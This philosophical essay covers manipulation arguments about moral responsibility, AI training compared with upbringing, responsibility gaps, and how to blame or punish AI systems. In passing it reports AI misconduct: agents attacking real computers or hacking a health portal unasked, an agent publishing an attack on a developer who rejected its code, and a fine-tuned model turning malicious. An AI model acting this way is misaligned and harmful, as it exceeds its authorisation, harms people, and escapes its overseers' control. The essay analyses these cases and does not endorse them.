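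We can test whether the manipulator's intention matters by considering a case with no manipulator. Natalie is as kind as Sally, but an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values overnight, and she kills her neighbour the next day. If Sally is blameless, it is hard to see why Natalie should be to blame just because nobody intended her to kill. Similarly, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines that Ernie's parents conceive him in the ordinary way, but with the intention that he will perform a certain act thirty years later. Fischer thinks their intention is irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible for that act.

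### Bypassing a person's capacities

Another soft-line reply focuses on how the agent's values changed. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes the relevant capacities as those a person uses to critically assess, endorse and sustain her values. The psychologists and the storm both bypassed these capacities. If someone had instead argued Sally into hating George, she could have examined and rejected the arguments. The philosopher Xiaofei Liu thinks cases like Natalie's create problems for this kind of view, but De Marco replies that such cases give its supporters no reason to focus on manipulators instead.

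This reply also explains a variation that should worry some incompatibilists. Paru is as kind as Sally until the psychologists change her, and she dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. The next day it is undetermined whether she will kill Peter, kill Pecker or pass out, and she kills Peter. She could have done otherwise even given exactly the same past, but she still seems blameless, so determinism can't be what excuses her.

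Diana doesn't bypass any of Ernie's capacities, because he had none when she made him. The table shows how each view judges three of these people, assuming that determinism is true but doesn't by itself rule out responsibility. Pereboom, who thinks determinism does rule it out, would say that none of them is responsible.

| What matters | Sally, changed by psychologists | Natalie, changed by a storm | Ernie, designed by a goddess |
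|---|---|---|---|
| Only her or his present attitudes (Frankfurt) | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| Whether someone else planned the act | Not responsible | Responsible | Not responsible |
| Whether something bypassed existing capacities | Not responsible | Not responsible | Responsible |

I think the bypassing view gives the most believable answers, but only if we can accept that Ernie is responsible. Many of its supporters do accept this, while holding that Sally is not responsible.

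In Pereboom's original version of Case 1, neuroscientists created Plum and steered his thinking by radio. Demetriou's *The Soft-line Solution* and the more recent *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) both argue that this case fails to support Pereboom's conclusion. If the scientists produce Plum's thoughts for him, he may not be acting intentionally at all, which would distinguish him from ordinary people whether or not determinism is true. In Pereboom's later version, the scientists only press a button once, which leaves more of the thinking to Plum. But it is then less obvious that he isn't responsible, since hunger or an insult can also make someone more selfish for an afternoon.

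### Making values one's own

Mele thinks a person's history matters, and he gives another example in which nobody commits a crime. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he has brainwashers secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now loves working all day and approves of her life whenever she reflects on it. Mele says Ann governs herself and Beth does not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

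That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether Beth is responsible for what she does. Fischer thinks that our reactions to manipulated people are really about their autonomy, or self-government, and that a person can be responsible without it. If Beth ignores a sick friend because she would rather finish a paper, the friend might hold her responsible even if she isn't autonomous.

Mele's condition is negative, since it specifies what a person's history must not contain. Roughly, a value is not authentically hers if she can't get rid of it and did not cause that inability herself. Sally's cruelty fails this test. Chuck may be just as unable to get rid of his cruelty, but it passes because he brought that inability about himself.

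Fischer and Ravizza propose a positive condition instead. As a person grows up, she has to take responsibility for the mechanism that produces her acts. She does this by seeing that her choices affect the world, accepting that she is a fair target of resentment and gratitude, and basing these beliefs on her experience in an appropriate way. A child does this gradually as people react to what she does. If Sally had taken responsibility only for her old way of deciding, the new one that the psychologists installed would not yet be hers.

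A clever manipulator could also give Sally those beliefs about herself. Fischer and Ravizza answer that she would not have acquired them in an appropriate way, but they need to explain what makes a way appropriate without just saying that it isn't manipulation. Their condition may also excuse people who are responsible for what they do. A philosopher who sincerely concludes that nobody is a fair target of resentment has apparently not taken responsibility for anything, yet we would still blame him for stealing.

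### Education and new agents

Parents also give children values the children did not choose. They praise a three-year-old for sharing long before she can judge whether sharing is good, and by the time she can, she may be unable to stop caring about other people. A cult that teaches children to hate outsiders starts just as early. Neither the parents nor the cult bypasses a mature capacity to assess values, because a three-year-old doesn't have one.

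We can better distinguish education from indoctrination by asking whether an upbringing develops a child's ability to assess what she has learned than by asking whether it instils good values. Good parents give more reasons as she gets older, answer her objections and let her meet people who disagree, while a cult punishes doubt and keeps other views out. Whether the values are good is a worse test because someone could drill a child in true moral rules so harshly that she could never think about them, and loving parents can pass on honest mistakes.

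A child can pass this test without being able to abandon every value. A kind woman may be unable to give up her horror of torture, but if she understands why torture is terrible, her upbringing has not damaged her judgement. Her judgement matters because, according to Wolf and Nelkin, a responsible person must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. Suppose the psychologists give Chuck Sally's old values, and he starts doing wonderful things for charity. Nelkin thinks he deserves praise, since he now does the right thing for the right reasons. Mele would say that the credit isn't his, and many people would probably agree.

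*Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) describes a man whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to share his values. The son becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis, abandons nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. His father set out to make him a soldier but left him able to change his values, which JoJo, the dictator's son, apparently could not have done.

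Historical views have more trouble with an agent that has only just come into existence. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of the greedy nurse, with what seem to be her memories. An hour later the copy poisons someone for money. On Fischer and Ravizza's view the copy is probably not responsible, because she has had no time to take responsibility for anything. But if she is innocent now, it is odd that she could become blameworthy simply by carrying on in the same way for a few months.

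A negative condition seems to suit the nurse's copy better, because nobody has overridden any values she had before. But Mele considers a devil who creates a person with certain values that the person cannot get rid of. He thinks it reasonable to call those values compelled, even though the person had no earlier capacities to bypass, and he does not require that the values come from another agent. The copy may therefore fail his test too, if she cannot get rid of her greed. Fischer still prefers a positive condition in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021). A structuralist avoids the difficulty by considering only what the copy is like now, which is the best argument for structuralism.

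### Can a manipulator blame the person he made?

It would be outrageous for Diana to condemn Ernie for the murder she planned. Todd developed this reaction into another argument against compatibilism, replacing Diana with God to avoid distractions. God designs a deterministic universe knowing everything that will happen in it, including that Ernie will kill Jones for selfish reasons. Todd claims that God can't blame Ernie, either because God lacks the standing to blame him or because Ernie isn't blameworthy, in which case nobody can fairly blame him. He goes through the usual ways of losing standing, such as hypocrisy and complicity, and argues that none of them applies to God. He concludes that Ernie isn't blameworthy, and that the best explanation is that compatibilism is false.

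Matt King replies that Todd's explanation doesn't account for why it seems much worse for God to blame Ernie than for Jones's widow to do so. If Ernie is simply blameless, God's blame is no worse than anyone else's. Complicity explains the difference better, since God is at least as involved in this murder as the man who sold the greedy nurse poison was in the murder she committed. Todd's picture of God adds a complication, because the murder may not have been wrong if a perfectly good being needed it to make the best possible world.

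The same reply applies to the brainwashed nurse. The people who brainwashed her can't reproach her for the killing whether or not she is to blame, so their lack of standing is no evidence that she is innocent.

### Training compared with upbringing

If AI training is like what the neuroscientists do to Plum, a system that met every other condition for responsibility might still be blameless. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the makers intended, how precisely they determined the agent's values, how much the agent can later revise those values, and whether the makers overrode values it already had.

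| | What the makers intend | Precision | Room for revision | Earlier self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plum in Case 1 | One killing | Exact | Little, since he acts on the altered reasoning | Overridden for this decision |
| Ernie | One act, thirty years later | Exact | As much as other people have, though Diana foresaw all of it | None |
| Ordinary upbringing | A decent character | Loose | Usually grows with age | None at first; later the child takes part |
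| Training a language model | General habits and some specific refusals | Loose | Within a task, but the model's numbers usually stay fixed | Disputable |

The aims of ordinary training are most like those of upbringing. Developers want a model to be honest and useful in millions of conversations they can't foresee, and they don't plan what it will do in most of them. But they could train a model to triple one named patient's morphine. That model would have much in common with Ernie, and making its outputs partly random would not change this, just as chance does not make Paru blameworthy.

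Training is much less like upbringing in how values can later be revised. The mercenary changed his mind over years, and the changes lasted. A language model can criticise one of its values in a long conversation, but the result doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless someone saves it or trains the model on it. Developers can revise the model permanently, but then the revision is theirs. Parents gradually lose this kind of power over a child, whereas developers can keep it for as long as they keep the model.

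It is hard to say whether later training overrides an earlier self. A model that has only learned to predict text seems to have no settled character to erase, as the base model's incoherent choices in Lazar's tests suggest, so its developers are not doing what the psychologists did to Sally. But once a model has a fairly stable character, further training could replace it with a very different one. If the model could also assess its own values, and the training bypassed that ability, the case would be much closer to Sally's.

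### Are designed systems always manipulated?

Hakli and Mäkelä think that a history of engineering is enough to rule out moral responsibility. They are willing to suppose that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions, moral understanding and the ability to reflect on its values, because whenever a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, an engineer can promise to build it. Their argument uses Mele's condition:

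1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some extent.
2. Values do not make an agent autonomous if it can't get rid of them and did not arrange this itself.
3. A robot needs some built-in goal before it can do or learn anything. In reinforcement learning, for example, this goal is to maximise a reward.
4. Other people program this goal, and the robot can't get rid of it.
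5. The robot is therefore not responsible for acts that stem from this goal.

They defend the same conclusion in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) and add that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible as members of a team with humans either.

Human beings also start with drives they didn't choose. A baby wants food and comfort and dislikes pain, and without such drives she would never learn anything. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only certain kinds of determination by outside factors undermine autonomy. But they also agree with Mele that a compelled value need not come from an agent. If so, it is hard to see why evolution doesn't compel the baby's drives just as engineers compel the robot's. They could say that the baby's drives leave open what kind of person she will become. But a robot's first goal might also leave open what kind of agent it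 will become, and then the argument would no longer apply to every robot.

The third step also fits language models badly. Developers use a reward to adjust the model's weights, but the procedure that calculates the reward is not normally part of the running model. Training that rewards honest answers may leave the model with a tendency to answer honestly, or to please whoever is reading, and neither is the same as a goal of maximising reward. Hakli and Mäkelä could restate their argument in terms of those tendencies, but they would then have to show that the model can't get rid of them, which is a question about particular systems rather than all designed agents.

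None of the compatibilist replies to the cases of Plum and Ernie treats being designed as a barrier to responsibility in itself. For Frankfurt, a designed system would need only the right structure of attitudes. If the manipulator's intention undermines responsibility, a system can be responsible only if its developers did not plan its particular acts. If bypassing undermines responsibility, later retraining may do so even if the first training does not. Fischer and Ravizza would require a period in which the system learned from experience to see itself as a fair target of blame. Only someone who thinks that Ernie is blameless *because Diana designed him* has a general reason to exempt designed systems, and she must explain why Ernie would be responsible if a storm had produced the same zygote.

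### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and gives the company's view of whether a trained character can belong to the system that has it. The document also helps to produce those values and behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), models use its principles during training to criticise and revise their own responses. A spokesperson told Fortune that models need to understand *why* Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways, so that they can apply broad principles to new situations.

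In Claude's constitution, Anthropic hopes that Claude's choices can be its own despite its training. It notes that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hopes Claude can have the kind of freedom that consists in acting from a coherent, rational character that it endorses, which is close to Frankfurt's view. This hope comes from the company that makes and sells Claude, and is not evidence that Claude has such freedom. Anthropic also concedes that Claude's agreement with the constitution is weak evidence that Anthropic got things right, because training on the document helps produce that agreement. Beth would likewise have told the dean that she loved her new life, because her values had been changed.

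The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, notes that Anthropic's constitution runs to more than 20,000 words and makes the company's official decision-making processes the final authority. In some respects the constitution resembles an education. Anthropic says it wants future models to look back on the document as a sincere attempt to explain their situation and the company's reasons for shaping them, whereas a cult would be unlikely to explain its methods to the children it raises. But giving a child reasons develops her judgement only if she can reject them, and when a model objects to a principle, its developers can train it until it stops objecting. Whether the training resembles education or indoctrination therefore depends on how developers respond to the model's objections, which a published document can't establish.

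The constitution lists "several Claude models" among its authors, but this does little to bring Claude closer to Chuck, who deliberately made himself what he is. The models that helped write it are not the later ones that developers train on the text, and training had already shaped what the earlier models contributed.

### Dispositions nobody intended

Training does not always produce the character that developers describe. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* quotes the constitution as saying that Claude may come to prefer a different pronoun during training, "even if we don’t target this". Other unintended effects are more troubling. Presumably nobody wanted models to lean towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, and Anthropic did not want Mythos 5 to argue itself into attacking real computers.

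In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing about morality or politics. Afterwards, the model gave malicious advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, whereas the original model never did. In a control version of the examples, the user asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class, and the model trained on those examples did not turn malicious.

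A disposition that nobody planted isn't necessarily the system's own. It would be if only a manipulator's intention could undermine ownership, but nobody planned what happened to Natalie, and her new cruelty doesn't seem to be her own. Phillips and Shaw's participants might still blame the system more, since its behaviour didn't match anyone's plan.

How the unintended disposition fits with the rest of the system matters more. The bias towards "no" looks like a quirk of wording that the model would probably disown if someone pointed it out, and Frankfurt could compare it to the unwilling addict's craving. The change in GPT-4o was broader, and the control version suggests that the model had learned something about the assistant's motives, not just a habit of writing bad code. An attributionist might therefore see the malice as more attributable to the model than the bias is, if a language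 model can have attitudes at all. A defender of the bypassing view would point out that the researchers had changed a previously helpful model without giving it a chance to object. On her view, the new malice would no more belong to the model than Chuck's values belong to Sally.

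## Who can be blamed or punished when an AI system does harm

If a hospital's AI system triples a patient's morphine and he dies, the developer can say that it never trained the model to do this. The hospital can say that it bought a product that had passed its tests, and the doctor on duty can say that nobody asked her. If the system isn't a moral agent, or if its values aren't its own, it makes no sense to blame the system either, and it looks as if nobody is to blame for his death.

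### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Matthias introduced in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The paper starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible if the machine works as the manufacturer said it would, and otherwise the manufacturer is. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

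Machines that learn don't fit this scheme well. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that chooses its route using its own records of what the ground looked like and how hard it was to cross. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that led it there, and the programmer can say that the decision depended on what the vehicle had learned after it landed. A lift in an office tower might learn from the traffic in the building and leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Such machines learn by trial and error, so some errors are part of how they are meant to work.

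The argument for a gap goes like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do.
2. Nobody who makes or uses a learning machine can predict or control everything it does.
3. For some of the harm it does, its makers and users are therefore not responsible.
4. The machine is not a fit target for blame or punishment.
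5. Nobody is therefore responsible for that harm.

Matthias argued mainly for the first three steps. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, also defended the fourth, using the example of an aircraft that chooses its own targets and deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but if this aircraft really makes its own decisions, the officer who sends it would be blamed for decisions he did not control. Sparrow thinks we can't punish the aircraft either, because it can't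 suffer.

He concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons. In his view, we owe it even to our enemies that someone accepts responsibility for killing them. He compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to control fully but understands too little to be responsible himself.

Unlike Matthias's machines, a language model doesn't usually change while it runs, so a developer can test the same model that the hospital will use. But the developer will still find it hard to predict what the model will do with a chart it hasn't processed before, because nobody can work out its future behaviour from its billions of parameters.

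### Answering for a risk

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) rejects the first step of the argument. A man who knows he has epilepsy goes for a drive, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but he knew this might happen and chose to drive. On this account, a person can be responsible for a harm if her decision contributed to it, she was able to weigh the risk, and she knew or should have known that that kind of harm could happen. An officer who sends out the aircraft knows that it might kill people it shouldn't, even though he doesn't know who they will be.

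The same chapter uses Sparrow's comparison to argue against him. If a child soldier shoots civilians, most people will blame the officer who gave him the gun. Sparrow could answer that it was already wrong to arm a child, whereas a hospital may have good reasons to use an AI system. Taking a risk is not enough for blame. If the driver had been free of seizures for ten years and his doctor had told him it was safe to drive, it would be much harder to blame him for the cyclist's injuries. To blame the hospital, we would have to show that it took an unreasonable risk, or took a reasonable one carelessly.

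Other philosophers also think human choices close most of the gap. Deborah Johnson argues that there will be responsibility gaps only if designers choose to allow them. Henrik Sætra says that people who use a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they decided to use it. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new technology.

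We already hold people responsible for harm done by animals they train or handle. A police dog decides where to run and whom to bite, and its handler can't predict every bite. If it attacks a bystander, we ask whether the trainer prepared it properly and warned the handler about its habits, and whether the handler should have let it loose in a crowd. We can ask similar questions about an AI developer and a hospital that uses its model. A developer has far more control over what a model is like than a breeder has over a dog, so we can reasonably expect more of the developer.

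Whether a developer could have foreseen a harm depends partly on how carefully anyone looked for it. After government testers found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed simulated attacks nobody had asked for, it became much harder for anyone who knew the result to call such an attack unforeseeable. If only actual knowledge counted, companies would have a reason to avoid testing their models. But a company that fails to run an obvious test is culpable for its ignorance, like the nurse who deleted the pharmacy's email.

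Even a careful person might not have expected some harms, and the 2025 chapter accepts that there could be a gap in those cases. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that such gaps are tolerable. Engineers might reasonably design a bridge to withstand a once-in-500-years storm. If a worse storm brings it down, nobody is to blame, and we don't conclude that it was wrong to build bridges. Simpson and Müller think armies may use autonomous weapons if these endanger civilians less than human soldiers do and the risk is as low as the technology allows.

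The 2025 chapter adds that we can sometimes get what we want from blame without blaming anyone. An engineer may be able to stop a system from repeating a mistake without punishing anyone, and a funeral can affirm that the dead person mattered. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* criticises Peter Königs's similar view, arguing that it makes no sense to say that responsibility gaps exist but needn't trouble anyone. The patient's widow would probably agree, because a funeral will not tell her whether the people who chose the system took enough care. She could learn that from an honest investigation, even one that found they had taken enough care.

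### More than one person to blame

On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's designers had also made mistakes. The 2025 chapter uses this disaster to distinguish a responsibility gap from the problem of many hands. Several people were to blame, but it was difficult to work out who was to blame for what.

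Many harms involving AI systems probably result from decisions by several parties. For example, a developer trains a model, another company connects it to a hospital's drug pumps, and a hospital manager decides that no doctor needs to approve its commands. Each can blame the others, but blame for one doesn't reduce the blame the others deserve. If the manager was reckless, the developer's failure to test the model is still just as serious.

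Sparrow says that when an agent acts autonomously, we can't hold anyone else responsible for its acts, though he admits in a note that this is an oversimplification. For example, a man who hires a killer is to blame for the murder along with the killer. Even if AI systems became moral agents, a company that carelessly released a dangerous one could be just as blameworthy as before. Someone who lies to a system that isn't a moral agent, as the hackers lied to Claude, is in much the same position as someone who uses an innocent agent to commit a crime.

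A victim's widow should receive enough compensation to cover her loss, and a court may have to divide that amount among the companies involved. But a company that pays a tenth of the compensation isn't necessarily a tenth as blameworthy as it would have been if it had caused the harm alone.

### Could anyone punish an AI system?

Sparrow considers punishing a machine by docking its wages, if it earned any, restricting its movements, sending shocks through its sensors or destroying it. He says none of these would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that mattered to us. For it to matter in this way, we would have to feel that we had wronged a machine if we found out we had punished the wrong one. But if machines could suffer like this, sending them to war would be no better than sending people, which would defeat the purpose of building them.

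The essay in The Gradient argues that a robot could deserve blame without being able to suffer. It imagines a robot that recognises moral reasons on the battlefield and has "machine guilt", an internal state that registers that it has done wrong, and how badly, and then changes how it chooses. Human guilt hurts, but on this view the pain matters mainly because it makes people learn, and it would be better if a robot could learn without it. The essay accepts that destroying or disabling such a robot might not strictly be punishment, so it uses "punishment*" to mean doing these things to express condemnation.

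This is a good reply to someone who simply enjoys seeing wrongdoers suffer, but a weaker one to a retributivist, because learning from a wrong is not the same as getting what one deserves for it. The essay also admits that engineers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong, which would make it hard to explain why anyone should punish them.

Current AI systems can be retrained, restricted in what they can do, or deleted. None of these measures clearly meets Hart's criteria for legal punishment. If the developer deletes the hospital's model, no legal authority has imposed the deletion, and the laws against killing apply to people and companies, not to software. A legislature could change both, but passing a law could not make deletion unpleasant for the model, which Hart's criteria also require.

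The three measures also serve the usual aims of punishment poorly:

| | Desert | Deterrence | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Imposes no suffering that anyone knows of | Changes what the model does directly, without giving it a reason to fear anything | Can include an explanation, but may work whether or not the model accepts it |
| Restriction | A burden only if the system has interests of its own | Removes the opportunity to do harm | The model can process an explanation, but normally keeps nothing from it afterwards |
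| Deletion | Possibly severe, if the system has an interest in continuing | Could affect other models only through what their training or input says about it | Leaves nothing to understand the message |

Deciding whom to punish is also difficult because the run that tripled the dose ended long before anyone investigated. If the developer deletes the model, it ends all the runs that did nothing wrong. If it retrains the model, later runs may have no record of the patient. Scott Panetti knew that he had killed two people despite his delusions, but a retrained model might have no information about the overdose unless someone put a report of it into the model's input.

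Retraining and restricting an AI system make more sense as ways to protect people than as punishment. They resemble the quarantine that Pereboom and Caruso propose for dangerous criminals. Deleting a model could be a punishment, but probably of its developer. A model can cost a great deal to train, so a court that ordered a company to delete one would burden the company heavily, and could do so to condemn the company's conduct.

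### People who want to punish machines anyway

In 2016, John Danaher described what he called a retribution gap. When something terrible happens, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it, but if a robot caused the harm, they may find no one who does. According to The Gradient, Danaher feared that they would then turn on a scapegoat, such as a programmer who had done nothing wrong. He also thought too many unpunished harms might lead people to take other theories of punishment more seriously. Steven Kraaijeveld replied that people can control their desire for retribution, as they already do when they learn a death was an accident.

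Some people seem willing to blame a robot. In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, a robot called Robovie judged a game in which participants had to find seven objects. Everyone found at least seven, but Robovie insisted they had found only five. Experimenters were secretly controlling the robot, though 71% of participants thought it was acting on its own. 65% said Robovie was at least partly accountable for its mistake, whereas nobody said this of a vending machine.

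Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, tested whether people would punish a machine even if they thought the punishment would do no good. They recruited 3,315 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read about a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human being, who was either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. Participants then rated whichever had caused the harm on a scale from 0 to 3.

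| Average rating (0 to 3) | AI programs and robots | Human beings |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible? | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| How much punishment? | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| How aware of what it or they did? | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Participants wanted to give machines more than half as much punishment as people, although they thought the machines were hardly aware of what they had done. Before reading the story, those in the machine groups had answered questions about punishing machines, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they denied that it would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They were also against letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation. And they were against giving machines physical independence (−0.55), without which it is hard to imagine what a criminal sentence could take away. A smaller study of 244 people, chosen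 to resemble the population, had similar results.

The participants were partly consistent, although Lima and colleagues call their answers contradictory. Those who thought punishment would deter machines wanted more of it (a correlation of 0.34), as did those who thought it would achieve retribution (0.28). Many participants gave the machines no punishment at all, but most wanted some, whether or not they thought it would work.

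Participants may have used "punish" to mean something like "fix". They did tend to think that machines could learn from their wrongs (0.55), and the researchers suggest that this could be an important part of the explanation. But participants who believed this more strongly did not want more punishment (correlation −0.02). The researchers also suggest that punishing a machine might show other people that the act was wrong, which seems more promising. A widow who wants the hospital to shut down its AI system may not care whether the system suffers, but may want the hospital to admit publicly that her husband should not have died.

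### Can a developer blame its own system?

Even if a future system meets every condition for being blameworthy, its developer may lack the standing to blame it, because the developer chose what to train the system on, decided to release it and made money from it. Similarly, in Todd's example, God plans a murder that Ernie commits. God can't condemn Ernie for it, and on King's view this is because God is complicit in the murder.

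Most developers are much less involved in what their systems do than God is in Ernie's murder, because they don't plan the harm and usually try to prevent it. Parents also shape their children, but we think a father can still reproach his son for bullying someone, especially if he tried to teach him kindness and admits what he did wrong himself. A developer that had tested its system honestly and corrected the faults it found might have similar standing to reproach the system, but it would not if it had ignored warnings from its own testers.

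But a father who blames his son doesn't usually escape a lawsuit by doing so. A company that says its system "went rogue" may be trying to protect itself, so others have reason to be suspicious even if the statement is true. The company's lack of standing to blame the system doesn't affect anyone else's standing to do so. If the system really were blameworthy, the patient's widow could blame both the system and the company that made it.

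### Officials and lawyers in 2026

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, thinks people should stop talking about AI systems as if they were people. Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, reports that he was asked about this at an event in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. The questioner said OpenAI had told Australia that one of its agents had hacked a government health portal, and asked how the law could deal with this. Ferguson replied that he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He claimed that in many cases where companies had said their systems broke loose, the records would show that the systems had done what people told them to do. He compared the systems to a hammer and said that the man who wields it should suffer the consequences.

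OpenAI's statement, as the questioner described it, doesn't settle who is to blame. It can be true that an agent hacked the portal, just as it can be true that a dog bit a child, but we would still need to know what instructions the agent had, whether anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect this, and who could have stopped it. Ferguson's answer deals only with the instructions, and even there it is too simple. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, nobody had told the models to attack real companies, whereas a hammer doesn't find targets on its own. Ferguson could drop the hammer comparison and keep his conclusion, since a dog's owner may have to answer for a bite she never ordered.

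Legal scholars have proposed ways to reach that conclusion without deciding whether AI systems have minds. Daniel Gervais and John Nay call an AI system a "phantom agent", because it affects people's rights but the law does not recognise it as someone who can be responsible. According to a law firm's summary published by Mondaq, they point out that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. A court could likewise treat what an AI system does as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. Gervais and Nay would have courts consider five things:

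- how far the system went beyond what a person told it to do;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles;
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust;
- how well anyone can explain what it did;
- where it was working, and how vulnerable its users were.

They don't want to make AI systems legal persons. In their words, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target."

Some legal authorities have already refused to let defendants shift responsibility to an AI system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A California law signed in October 2025, AB 316, bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't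 have foreseen it.

Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, wants courts to trace a harm back through the decisions people made. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes five layers of decisions: what goal the system should have, how to train it, where to use it and with what safeguards, what instructions to give it, and how to monitor it afterwards. At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused harm they could have foreseen, and how to divide responsibility. If a user deliberately bypasses safeguards that the company knew were weak, both may be responsible.

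Hilbert's approach suits the hospital case well, because it separates the developer's choices from those of the manager who let the system control the pumps. The widow would still have trouble proving what went wrong inside a system she can't inspect. Hilbert therefore suggests that when a foreseeable harm occurs, courts could presume the company was careless unless it shows otherwise.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a classification of AI systems by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Inspired by medieval English laws about animals, they compare each system to an animal according to how dangerous it is and whether anyone can be held responsible for it. New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, is a Pomeranian because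 it had an owner and did limited harm. A system that decides which emergency patients to treat first is a pit bull. An open model that thousands of people have copied and altered is a fox, and a dangerous system that nobody controls is a wolf.

The owner is liable for AI systems classed as pit bulls or Pomeranians. The scholars want governments to keep wolves away from anything dangerous, and Weinstock suggests that such systems carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owners and what they are allowed to do. If nobody can trace a system to a human being, he would hold the system itself liable, much as the law does with a corporation. His proposal differs most from Gervais and Nay's on this point. To pay compensation, the system would need its own money or insurance, a requirement that Lima's participants disliked. Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools, which could compensate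 victims whether or not anyone regards the system as a legal person.

### Escaping blame and taking too much of it

Critics of machine responsibility fear that companies will use it to protect themselves. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, calls this "responsibility laundering". Its main example is Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free programming library. After he rejected an AI agent's code, the agent published an article attacking him. The person who ran the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said that it had acted on its own with little oversight. This excuse is also an admission, because the person had chosen to give the agent the means to publish articles and then hardly supervised it.

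AIhub similarly warns that calling a system's ability to work independently "moral agency" makes it easier for people to deflect responsibility. Blaming the system need not reduce anyone else's share of the blame, but people may reason as if it did. In Lima's experiment, participants considered a machine's supervisor less responsible when the machine was completely autonomous, but considered the other people and companies involved, such as the manufacturer, more responsible. The word "autonomous" therefore moved blame from one party to another, so a hospital could have a reason to use it even if a manufacturer did not.

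The essay in Truthdig proposes that every agent should have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorised what it may do and can always switch it off. This person would remain answerable even if the agent did something she had not authorised. The requirement would have made it much harder for the owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh to hide. But it could provide the scapegoat that Danaher feared. A hospital might name a junior doctor who had no real say in buying the system, and blame her when it failed.

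The bioethicist partly anticipates this by insisting that the person's authority must be real. A person can also be answerable without being liable. The named doctor would have to explain what she had authorised and checked, and her explanation might show that she had done nothing wrong. Under Hilbert's presumption of carelessness, a careful company could clear itself in a similar way.

Matthias originally worried that people would suffer unjustly for the acts of machines they could not control. This worry is much more serious if those people face prison than if they have to pay compensation. The pharmacist who innocently supplied drugs on forged prescriptions had good reason to complain, because the court convicted the pharmacy of a crime. A developer would have much less reason to complain if it had to compensate the widow for an error that no reasonable test would have revealed, since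 it chose to sell the system and could have insured against such errors. But it would be unfair to condemn the developer as if it had been careless.
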